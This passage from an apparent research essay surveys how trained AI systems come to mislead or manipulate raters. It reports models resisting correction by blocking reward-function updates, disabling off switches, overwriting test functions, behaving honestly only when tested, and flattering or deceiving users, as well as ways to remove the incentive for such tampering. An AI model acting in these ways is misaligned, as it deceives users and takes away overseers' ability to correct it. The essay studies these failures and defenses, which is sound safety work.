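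This supports Williams and colleagues' prediction about the direction of the effect in a product used by real people, but it doesn't confirm that models target a few susceptible users. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT's memory of a user made flattery worse in some cases, and that it has no evidence of a broad effect. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the withdrawal, reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If 2% of them were susceptible, that would be ten million people.

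OpenAI's account is also an early assessment of its own mistake. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI gives no figures separating the effect of the ratings from the rest. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Withdrawing the update doesn't settle whether he is right, since OpenAI says the signal is often useful.

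### When the model supplies the choices

In RLHF, raters usually compare replies that the model itself has written. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show that this lets a model's habits enter the training data even if no rater likes them. If a model's better replies also happen to promote a certain brand, raters will choose them for their quality. Because the data show only which reply won, the reward model may learn to favour the brand too.

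To test this, Hahm and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, so that when a prompt contained the words "can you", about half of its replies were good and mentioned AI, and the other half were poor and didn't. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, ranked the replies in place of human raters. In 41.21% of comparisons, the preferred reply mentioned AI and the rejected one didn't, and in 0.12% the reverse was true. When people labelled replies in the same way, the pattern was similar, at 36.05% and 1.31%.

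When two replies were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without the word "AI" higher 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings scored the reply with "AI" higher in 76.9% of such pairs. Training against that reward model then raised the share of replies mentioning AI from 19.4% to 100%.

A simpler method, best-of-N sampling, shows how this kind of amplification works. The model writes N replies, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. In a version without the "can you" trigger, 45.4% of single replies mentioned AI. If the reward model always preferred those replies, the best of four would mention AI whenever at least one of them did, which is about 91% of the time ($1 - 0.546^4$). The measured rate was 81.6% with four replies and 97.2% with 16.

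The same thing happened, to varying degrees, with nine other habits, including sexist propaganda, promoting Tesla and expressing a wish to continue existing. It also happened when Hahm and colleagues used reward models from elsewhere that had not been trained on the skewed data, because the replies with the habit really were better. When they made the two kinds of reply about equally good, the effect disappeared.

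Removing the habit tended to limit how much the replies improved. Hahm and colleagues tried three reward models designed to resist gaming, and two of them slowed the habit's spread, but the replies improved less. Collecting new comparisons from the trained model suppressed the habit by the fifth round, again with less improvement. This worked because almost every reply now had the habit, so the preferred and rejected replies usually shared it.

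The raters in this study correctly judged which reply was better, but training still selected a habit that nobody had asked for. Because the raters weren't deceived about quality, the study gives indirect evidence on whether models learn to mislead them. The model also doesn't need to know that it is in training, and the habit doesn't need to be a means of getting reward. This distinguishes alignment tampering from feedback tampering by an agent that influences its evaluators to raise its score.

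Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and habit, and it is still unknown whether such links arise in ordinary training. But when they mixed the skewed comparisons into an ordinary dataset, 5% was enough to produce a comparable effect.

### Whether the model intends to mislead

Wen and colleagues also examined their models with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had built a probe to detect a model that others had deliberately trained to sabotage code, and it scored 99.3% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A similar probe did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' models, even after they tried to improve it.

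The failure could mean that the models weren't doing anything like deliberate deception, or that they were doing it in a form the probe hadn't been trained on. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking* treats a result like this as a failure of the probe to transfer between tasks, not as proof that the model has no representation of deception. The result is therefore weak evidence either way, but it is a reason not to assume that a detector for planted deception will catch the unplanned kind.

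Williams and colleagues let trained models reason privately in writing before replying. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good. Quite often it also described a plan to manipulate or deceive the user for that purpose, which the reply left out. This may not show intent, because the training hadn't involved written reasoning, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produces its behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare the reasoning to the elaborate justifications people find for something they were already inclined to do.

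The targeting experiment gives firmer evidence that a model can represent something about its rater, because the same model gave different advice to two users who differed only in their character traits. The model could do this by learning to associate certain traits with certain replies, without any goal of changing what the user thinks. Williams and colleagues also note that models usually have no information about paid raters, so training on those raters' judgments can only favour tricks that work on raters in general.

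Højmark and colleagues come closer to showing intent, because they varied a model's beliefs about the grader and its behaviour changed to match. They didn't test whether such beliefs would lead the model to deceive a human rater.

There is also some evidence against a general drift towards dishonesty. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared how often open models faked compliance with a request, instead of complying or refusing, before and after training on preferences. The models faked compliance slightly less often after this training, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only six models, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

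### Whether raters stay changed

None of these studies checked whether training had changed the raters' standards. Wen and colleagues measured single judgments. Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and most of their training covered only one or two exchanges. When they tried up to ten, training became unstable and didn't noticeably increase harmful behaviour. They attribute this to their method, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over longer periods improve.

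Separate research shows that AI systems can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. Elite competitive debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something neutral did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes.

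In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

The advantage came largely from volume. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. Across all the groups, persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and accuracy made little difference. The proportion of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether participants felt their partner had lied to them.

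This matters for anyone who relies on raters to notice false statements, but it shows ability rather than incentive, because Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI systems to persuade and didn't use the participants' answers for training. The experiments also can't show whether a model trained on approval would use this ability on its raters.

Hackenburg and colleagues made a rare measurement of lasting change by asking 2,782 of the participants about the same political positions five to ten months later. The effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was still distinguishable from zero, while the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which wasn't. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

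So one conversation can have a small effect that lasts most of a year, at least on political opinions. The same may not hold for the standards people use to judge an assistant, and rating one repeatedly could either strengthen the effect or make people more wary. Hackenburg and colleagues expect the consequences to depend on how often people talk to AI systems. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first post about the withdrawn update, in which OpenAI admits that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

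## Does optimizing the current reward function remove the incentive?

The models in these studies learned to mislead people because misleading replies earned more reward. Designers can try to prevent an agent from tampering with its reward, but a capable agent may find ways around their defences. Current-RF optimization instead has the agent plan by scoring every future state it predicts with the reward function implemented now, so the agent gains nothing by changing that function later. This method applies the observation-utility design to reinforcement learning.

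### Machines that can rewrite their own goals

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that defines its goal. The program searches for a proof that a rewrite would bring higher utility than leaving the code alone, as measured by its current utility function, and makes the rewrite only once it has the proof. Schmidhuber says the program can't switch to a bogus utility function that promises huge rewards, because the new function would have to be better according to the old one.

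Hibbard proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions*, but only that some optimal policy leaves the utility function alone. Other optimal policies might still change it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes if the agent judges the future with its current utility function and correctly predicts how a change would affect its later actions.

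One example from the literature is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. If the agent evaluates the future with whatever utility function it will have then, it submits the command. If it uses its current utility function, it predicts that it would no longer have a reason to win after the change, so it keeps playing chess.

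These results protect the function but not the information it receives. Schmidhuber's typical utility function adds up the reward inputs that the program expects. The program would keep this formula, but it might still prove that interfering with the inputs is useful. In the same way, the chess agent might alter the chessboard program to report wins. Protecting a function also doesn't make it a good one. Schmidhuber mentions "uninteresting" environments where the best policy is to activate a pleasure centre repeatedly, as fast as possible. In such an environment, the program may delete most of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs.

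### One change to the objective

Everitt and colleagues credit Schmidhuber with the idea and apply it to agents whose reward function can change while they work. When a standard agent chooses an action at time $k$, it maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

where $m$ is the last time step and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force when state $S_t$ arrives. A current-RF agent maximizes the expected value of

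$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

The two sums differ only in a subscript. If the agent steps on a tile that flips a reward parameter, it changes $\Theta_{k+1}$ and perhaps later reward functions, but none of these appear in the second sum. The agent might score more if $\Theta_k$ were different, but $\Theta_k$ was already set when the agent chose its action.

The agent has to be able to check what the current reward function would return for a state that hasn't happened. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, gave an agent this access in a rocks and diamonds game where pushing words around changes what earns reward. The game initially rewards diamonds, but there are more rocks. A standard agent learned to push the reward word and collect rocks. The agent that optimized the current reward function left the word alone. It earned less observed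 reward but did much better at collecting diamonds.

This agent learned separate estimates of how many rocks and how many diamonds would end up in the goal area, and it maximized whichever the current reward function rewarded. It didn't simulate possible futures. This method is easy when there are only two things to count. Everitt and colleagues think that designers could fairly easily make most agents that plan with a model of the world optimize the current reward function, but that other agents may be harder to convert.

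Language models trained with GRPO are a harder case, because the training program computes the reward and the network never uses a reward function. Wu and Tang's models, for example, gained reward by overwriting the function that ran their tests. Overwriting it would have earned nothing if the training program had scored every solution with an untouched copy of the original tests. But this works only if the model can't reach the copy, whereas a planner that judges the future with its current reward function has no reason to change that function even when it can.

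### Planning for a function that may change

A current-RF agent optimizes $\Theta_1$ at time 1 and $\Theta_2$ at time 2. If the function changes in between, the agent may push rocks into the goal area for several steps and then remove them to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this behaviour *time-inconsistent* (TI) and describe two kinds of agent that deal with it differently.

A *TI-considering* agent predicts that its later actions will serve whatever reward function it has by then. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it controlled all its later actions and they would all serve its current reward function. This assumption is false whenever the reward function changes, but the agent is deliberately designed to make it.

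Suppose the budget assistant's reward function mistakenly rewards it for every entry it processes, correct or not. Tonight the company will install a function that rewards accuracy, and three working days remain. The current function gives 9 points a day for hasty work, 5 for careful work and 0 for no work. The new function will give 8 points a day for careful work. The assistant can leave the update alone, block it, or install a function that gives 10 points a day whatever it does, which would leave it no reason to work. Blocking the update or installing the other function carries a 1-point penalty for effort.

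| What the assistant does tonight | Standard agent's estimate | TI-considering agent's estimate | TI-ignoring agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the update alone | 24 | 15 | 27 |
| Blocks the update | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Installs the "always 10" function | 29 | −1 | 26 |

The standard agent judges its options by the reward it will receive, so it installs the "always 10" function. The TI-considering agent expects the update to make it work carefully, which is worth only 15 under its current reward function, so it blocks the update. The TI-ignoring agent expects to keep working hastily whatever happens, so it sees no reason to give up reward to interfere. The next morning it has the new function and works carefully, contrary to its plan.

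The causal influence diagrams show where these differences come from. For an agent choosing its first action, the paths through the next reward function are:

- **Standard agent:** action 1 → function 2 → reward 2
- **TI-considering agent:** action 1 → function 2 → action 2 → state 3 → reward 3, as computed by function 1
- **TI-ignoring agent:** none

Scoring with the present reward function removes the arrow from function 2 to the reward. The TI-considering agent can still affect its reward through function 2, because that function will guide its next action. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence function 2 is to preserve it, in the sense of keeping later actions optimal by the present function. It could therefore accept a rewrite that didn't change its behaviour. The TI-ignoring agent plans as if function 1 would also guide action 2, which removes the remaining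 path from function 2 to the reward.

In the version of the grid that starts by rewarding rocks, the TI-considering agent avoids the user and the parameter tiles and collects rocks. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't avoid the user, so the user corrects its reward function and it collects diamonds, as intended.

The TI-ignoring agent succeeds partly because of the layout. The user's tile is directly below the agent's starting square, so the agent would have to go around it to avoid correction. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there, and it would collect rocks.

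The 2016 paper had already compared these designs but favoured agents that foresee the effects of changing themselves, which it called "realistic". It measured success by the agent's original utility function and assumed that this function captured what the designers wanted. Under that assumption, an agent should protect its function, but in the grid the first function is wrong, so protecting it does harm. The paper acknowledged that a realistic agent would resist designers who wanted to correct its goal, and that an agent still learning its goal might even change itself so that it stopped learning.

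The TI-ignoring agent has the opposite weakness, because it has no reason to protect a good function. Without the 1-point cost, it would value all three options in the table at 27 and might choose any of them. It could damage its own function by accident, and it wouldn't stop someone else from replacing it. The choice between the two designs depends on whether designers worry more about accidental changes or about an agent that blocks their corrections.

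### What the claims assume

Everitt and colleagues claim that the TI-considering agent has no instrumental goal for its reward function except to preserve it, and that the TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence it at all. They derive both claims from three assumptions, each of which rules out certain arrows in the diagram.

| Assumption | What it rules out | TI-considering agent needs it | TI-ignoring agent needs it |
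|---|---|---|---|
| Private | The reward function directly affects the state of the world | Yes | Yes |
| Uninformative | The reward function gives information about how the state will change | Yes | No |
| State-based | The reward for a moment depends on which function is in force then | Yes | Yes |

A reward function is not private if others can see it and respond to it. Suppose a supplier gives better terms to assistants whose reward functions favor keeping agreements. Either kind of agent might then gain by adopting such a function to win the supplier's trust, because the change would affect the world directly. Everitt and colleagues raise this possibility in general terms, describing an agent that changes its function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate.

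The second assumption fails if the reward function, or someone's reaction to a change in it, helps to predict what will happen. For example, the budget assistant could alter its reward function slightly and see whether the user corrects it. If so, the assistant learns that the user checks its work and is likely to notice a missed bill. A TI-considering agent might tamper to find this out. A TI-ignoring agent gains nothing from this, provided it also plans as if its later selves wouldn't see the later reward functions.

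The third assumption excludes reward functions that refer to their own successors. Suppose the current function returns whatever score the function in use that day gives. An agent that optimizes the current function is then a standard reward maximizer again, and it gains by installing the "always 10" function. Designers could also break the assumption less obviously, for example by giving a bonus whenever the assistant runs the latest version of its reward function. The assistant could then gain by changing which version it runs.

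Everitt and colleagues expect that many real settings won't fully satisfy these assumptions, but stating them lets designers check each case against them. For example, an assistant comes closer to meeting the privacy condition if nobody outside the company can inspect its reward function than if the company publishes it.

### Which learning algorithms ignore interference

Ordinary learning algorithms differ in whether they take outside interference into account. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied settings where the action carried out can differ from the one the agent chose, as when a supervisor stops a robot. Modifying an action differs from changing a reward function, but in both cases something other than the agent's present plan determines what it does later.

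Two of the algorithms they compared, Q-learning and Sarsa, learn a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, the algorithm moves this value towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state and $a'$ a next action. In Q-learning, $a'$ is the action with the highest value. In Empirical Sarsa, it is the action that the agent carries out next, including any forced on it. In Virtual Sarsa, it is an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if a supervisor then replaces it.

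Suppose a supervisor often stops a robot in a corridor on the way to its goal. Q-learning values the corridor by the best action there, which is to walk on, so the robot has no incentive to disable its off switch. Empirical Sarsa also counts the times the robot stood still when estimating the corridor's value, so the estimate is lower and the robot learns that disabling the switch increases its reward.

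Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn the same values as they would if nobody interfered. The proofs cover learners that keep a separate value for every state and action and try each combination without end. The experiments also included evolution strategies, which vary whole policies and keep what earns the most total reward. The algorithms played three small games:

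- In the first, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it has disabled its off switch.
- In the second, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random.
- In the third, the agent chooses between a simulated and a real task, both with a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in each. If the agent picks the real task, the supervisor tests its policy in the simulation and, if it cheats there, aborts the real task at a cost of 3.

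| Algorithm | Disables its off switch | Drinks the whisky | Simulated or real task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Choose reality, would cheat in both, and get caught |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation and cheats there |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Choose reality, behave well when simulated, and cheat in reality |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa resemble the TI-ignoring agent, and Empirical Sarsa resembles the TI-considering one. An algorithm that ignores interference doesn't resist interruption, but as the whisky game shows, it also doesn't avoid damaging itself. Designers can get good behaviour in both games only if they can decide which interventions the algorithm treats as changes to its actions and which as part of how the world works.

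Evolution strategies got the most reward in the third game by learning to look honest when tested. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa were caught on every real task. Langlois and Everitt consider these two arguably the most desirable of the four algorithms, because their failures show the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

Whether an algorithm ignores interference depends on which next action it counts when it values a state. Earlier researchers had thought it depended on whether the algorithm was off-policy, and so able to learn about a policy other than the one it follows, or on-policy, and so learning about the policy it is following. But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores interference.

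But ignoring interference meets only one of the two requirements of current-RF optimization. A Q-learning agent still learns from the reward it receives, so it could learn to step on the parameter tiles. To remove that incentive, designers would also have to score the agent's experience with the present reward function.

### When the reward function scores a person

Suppose the company retrains the budget assistant's reward function every month on users' ratings. A standard agent could gain by persuading users to rate flattery highly this month, so that next month's function would reward flattery more. A TI-ignoring agent would gain nothing from this, because it doesn't consider next month's function when it plans. A TI-considering agent, however, could gain by tampering with feedback to keep the current function from changing, for instance by assuring users that it works well.

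A TI-ignoring agent doesn't try to corrupt feedback, but it doesn't seek feedback either. Like the delivery drone that judged every outcome by its present probabilities, it has no reason to ask whether it is doing the right thing. Everitt and colleagues warn that designers can build such an agent by mistake if they write a program that forms a best guess at the intended reward function and then scores all its plans with that guess. The program will ignore anything it could learn later.

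The agent can also corrupt feedback without gaining from it. If the current reward function favours flattery, the assistant will flatter, and its users may become content with worse work. Their ratings then train the next reward function to favour flattery more. The method removes the motive to influence the ratings but doesn't prevent the influence, and Everitt and colleagues leave side effects to future work.

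The hard case is a present function that scores what a person says or feels. Suppose it returns the rating that the user gives at each step. The user's standards are then part of the state, and the relevant path is

- action 1 → user's standards in state 2 → reward 2

Current-RF optimization leaves this path in place because it doesn't go through a later reward function. In the earlier three-step example, lowering the user's expectations earned a higher total than honest replies. The reward function "whatever rating the user gives" is the same at all three steps, so replacing $\Theta_t$ with $\Theta_k$ leaves both totals unchanged. Both kinds of current-RF agent would lower the user's expectations, and the TI-considering agent would also try to stop the designers from replacing the function.

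Everitt and colleagues restrict their guarantee to reward tampering and leave reward misspecification as a separate, open problem. A function that returns the user's rating gives high reward when the user has learned to expect little, so on their account an agent that exploits this is gaming a misspecified function. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues had already warned that protection against self-modification is "of little consolation" if the original function is bad. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the models' wrong answers became more convincing without the models needing to alter their reward functions.

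Whether this solves the hard problem depends partly on how we define that problem. Everitt equated it with feedback tampering, and under the paper's assumptions a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to tamper with the feedback that trains its later reward functions. Demski's hard problem is that an agent meant to satisfy a person can gain by making that person easier to satisfy. If the current reward function returns the person's rating, optimizing it leaves that gain as large as before. I think the method solves the part of the problem that comes from updating the function, and the rest now depends on which function we choose.

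 The designers' choice is between a function that consults the user and one that doesn't.

A reward model that is trained once and then frozen is a compromise between the two. It scores the text of a reply without input from the current user, so the assistant can't raise its score by lowering that user's standards, unless the model also scores what the user writes back. But the frozen model keeps its original raters' mistakes, including any preference for replies that misled them. Correcting those mistakes requires new feedback, much of which would come from people who have been talking to the assistant.

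## Can an agent learn from people without gaining by influencing what they say?

In *uninfluenceable learning*, an agent can keep learning its reward function from the people it works with, but its actions can't change the result it should expect from that learning. It may still gain by asking questions, but not by influencing the answers.

Suppose a person is equally likely to want A or B. Doing A when they want it is worth 10, doing B when they want it is worth 2, and doing the unwanted one is worth 0. The agent can ask a neutral question, which the person answers truthfully. Or it can prompt the person so that they say "A" regardless of which they want, but this subtracts 1 from the value.

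A learner that takes every answer at face value expects 6 from the neutral question, since it is equally likely to hear "A" and earn 10 or hear "B" and earn 2. If it prompts, it is sure to hear "A" and expects 10 − 1 = 9, so it prompts.

A learner that knows a prompted answer is uninformative also expects 6 from the neutral question. After prompting, it would still think A and B equally likely. Its best option would be to do A, which is right half the time, so it expects 5 − 1 = 4 from prompting and asks the neutral question.

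The true value of prompting is 4 in both cases. The first learner misestimates this value because it treats the answer as determining the goal, while the second uses the answer as evidence about a goal that was fixed before it acted.

### How an agent can rig its own learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn this difference into a definition. Let $h$ be the complete record of the agent's actions and observations, and let a learning process $\rho$ give the probability of each reward function $R$ in light of that record. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule $\eta$ assigns reward functions to possible worlds $\mu$ so that

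$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The world determines the right reward function, and the record matters only because it shows the agent which world it is in.

A weaker property is that the process is *unriggable*, meaning that the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the agent might end up with is the same whatever the agent does. The face-value learner's process is riggable, because the neutral question leads to an even mixture of the two goals, while prompting always leads to A.

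Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the properties with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Being a banker earns a reward of 10 and being a doctor earns 1.

| What the child believes about the parents | Learning process | Why |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals the same fact |
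| Each is equally likely to name either career, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds are even whomever the child asks, but if the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | The child picks a career by picking a parent |

In the riggable case, suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. It gives up a point it would rather have kept under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this, and that every riggable process would lead to it if the designers reassigned which reward function each answer selects.

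An unriggable learning process can still lead to bad behavior. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without changing which side it will play. The swap leaves the average reward function the same, but the agent will now get reward when its opponent wins. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

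Armstrong and colleagues also show that, if the set of possible worlds is large enough, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every record, and so the same best behaviour. In the career example, the counterpart assigns odd reward functions to some worlds, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. I take this as a warning that even an uninfluenceable process can attach the wrong reward function to each world, so the method's safety depends on the rule $\eta$.

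### Treating feedback as evidence

The most straightforward uninfluenceable design is what Everitt and colleagues call direct learning. The agent tries to maximize the intended reward function $\Theta_*$, which it can't observe, and uses the feedback $D$ to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\Theta_* \mid D, \text{actions}) \propto P(\Theta_*)\, P(D \mid \Theta_*, \text{actions})$$

The last factor, the *likelihood*, is the probability of a piece of feedback given what the agent did and what the person wants. For the second learner in the A-or-B example, a prompted "A" has likelihood 1 whichever option the person wants, so hearing it doesn't change the learner's beliefs about which option that is.

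In the causal influence diagram, no arrow leads from the agent to $\Theta_*$. The feedback affects the reward only by way of the agent's own later actions:

- action 1 → feedback → action 2 → state → reward

So the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. This result requires that the feedback can't directly affect the world or the reward, and that it can't be a clue to anything except the intended reward function. Current-RF optimization needs similar assumptions.

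*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to a game between a person and a robot. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, assuming that the person pursues it efficiently and alone. In the cooperative version, only the person knows the reward function, but both players receive the reward it gives, so the robot has a reason to learn the function and the person has a reason to teach it.

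In their example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$. The person first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52 and the robot starts out thinking that every value is equally likely. Someone working alone would make two paperclips. If the person does that here, the robot infers that they strongly prefer paperclips and makes 90, for a total of 47.84. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot infers that they have little preference and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The person gives up 0.04 at first and gains 3.2 later.

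A robot in this game gains nothing by tricking the person into making paperclips, because its payoff depends on $\theta$ and not on what the person shows it. But to learn $\theta$, it has to know how the person chooses what to show. Two paperclips made by a person who is teaching support a different conclusion about $\theta$ than two made by a person who works as if alone.

### When the model of people is wrong

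Suppose the designers of the A-or-B learner write a rule that anyone who asks for A wants A, and forget to make an exception for prompted answers. The agent learns from experience that prompting always produces "A". If it uses that experience to predict answers but uses the designers' rule to interpret them, it again expects 9 from prompting.

Those two beliefs contradict each other, since only half of the prompted people would say "A" if prompted answers were honest. An agent that also used the designers' rule to predict answers would expect to hear "B" half the time, and would value prompting at 6 − 1 = 5. The value of 9 comes from combining a learned model of what people will say with a fixed and mistaken model of what their answers mean. This could easily happen in a system where one part keeps learning to predict people and the designers specified another part in advance.

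The rule doesn't have to be completely wrong, either. If it assigns probability $q$ to a prompted "A" being true, prompting is worth $10q - 1$, which is more than 6 when $q$ is above 0.7.

More data wouldn't reveal the right $q$. Suppose a company asks 100 people the neutral question and 50 say "A", then prompts another 100 and all of them say "A". The company now knows that prompting changes answers, but not which answers are true. Prompting may override the people who want B, or everyone may want A and half may be too shy to say so without encouragement. The company can't tell which, because it has recorded only what people said. Labelled examples couldn't rule out the wrong idea of bridge-building for the same reason. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the agent can't learn the likelihood from the feedback, so the designers must specify it.

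The usual choice is a *Boltzmann-rational* model, in which people tend to pick whatever serves them best but sometimes make mistakes:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \theta) \propto e^{\beta\, v(\text{answer},\, \theta)}$$

Here $v$ is what the person gets if the agent acts on the answer, and $\beta$ sets how reliably they choose the better option. With $\beta = 0.5$, someone who wants A says so 99% of the time, and someone who wants B says so 73% of the time, because less is at stake. By this model, a prompted "A" is 79% likely to be true. An agent that is sure its prompting will produce an "A" expects 6.9 from prompting and 5.7 from the neutral question. The model assumes that people's answers serve their own goals, even when the agent has prompted an answer that serves its own.

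A wrong model can also make an agent ignore a valid correction. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. Two blocks are already stacked. The next block has to go at the side to make the shape the person wants, but it could go at the side or on top to make a rival shape. The robot assumes that the person chooses at random among the moves that would be best if the person were building alone.

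Suppose the robot starts out 25% confident in the right shape, and the person puts a block at the side. The person would be certain to make that move if building the right shape, and 50% likely to make it if building the rival. The robot's confidence therefore rises only to 40%, and it finishes the rival shape. A block on top would only have confirmed the robot's mistake. Whenever the robot's initial confidence is below one third, no move by the person can stop it from finishing the rival shape.

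Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is to have the robot assume that the person chose the move to inform it. They prove that in a certain class of these games, the robot can then learn the goal in a single turn. They argue that the assumption also makes the robot more responsive to people who aren't deliberately teaching. The remedy doesn't address moves that the robot caused.

### Forbidding actions that would bias the evidence

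The mismatch between predicting answers and interpreting them can also serve as a warning sign. In value reinforcement learning, which Everitt and Hutter proposed in 2016, the agent treats its observed reward as evidence about an unknown utility function $u$. For each state $s$ and reward $r$ that might follow an action, it works out how likely each utility function would then be, and averages the values they give to that state:

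$$\bar{u}(s, r) = \sum_{u} C(u \mid s, r)\, u(s)$$

Here $C$ stands for the agent's beliefs about the utility function, and $B$ stands for its predictions of states and rewards. The value of the action, $V(a)$, is the average of $\bar{u}$ over those predictions. This alone doesn't help, because $V(a)$ always equals the value an ordinary reward agent would give the action.

Everitt and Hutter show why with their chess player. Suppose it assigns probability 2/3 to the true utility function, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to another, under which losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report 1. Only the second function values a lost game at 1, so the agent would become certain of that function and therefore values this plan at 1.

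Their solution is to allow only *consistency-preserving* actions. In every state that such an action might lead to, the two sets of beliefs must agree on the probability of each reward:

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

With the rigged sensor, the agent predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, but its beliefs about the utility function give that reward a probability of 1/3, so it can't rig the sensor. Everitt and Hutter prove that, among the allowed actions, the value reduces to

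$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

so the agent judges states by its present beliefs about $u$. Losing on purpose is then worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

The same constraint blocks prompting in the A-or-B example, because the agent predicts "A" with certainty while its beliefs about what the person wants give "A" only 50%. It allows the neutral question, and the designers don't have to list the ways of prompting someone. The agent can still learn, which Everitt and Hutter explain by comparison with looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. They adapt the constraint from Armstrong's principle of conservation of expected ethics, which appeared in his 2015 paper on motivated value selection.

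A test of the agent used a toy model with 20 states, where the sensor could report the reward accurately, reverse it, or always report the lowest or highest value. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent always chose a state where the sensor reported the highest value. The constrained agent could usually choose only states where the sensor was accurate.

The theory covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also requires the agent's predictions to match its beliefs about the utility function whenever nobody has tampered, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how well it works when they match only approximately. Suppose 60% of people want A, and the agent's predictions reflect this, but its beliefs about the utility function still give A a 50% chance. Under a strict reading, the constraint would then forbid even the neutral question. The constraint also removes only the agent's motive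 to tamper, so accidents and tampering by others remain possible.

### What the person would have said

Another way to avoid specifying the likelihood is to ask what feedback the person would have given if the agent had behaved in some harmless way. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with an envelope. Telling an agent to maximize the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago is safe, because the agent can't change what they wrote. Telling it to maximize whatever the envelope will contain in an hour gives it a reason to write its own reward function. But the designers could tell it to maximize what the envelope would have contained in an hour if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but this gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

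In general, the designers choose a fixed *safe policy*. The agent predicts what the reward function would have become under that policy, then optimizes this *counterfactual reward function* in the real world. In the A-or-B example, the safe policy could be to ask the neutral question. Prompting doesn't reveal how the person would have answered that question, so it is again worth 4.

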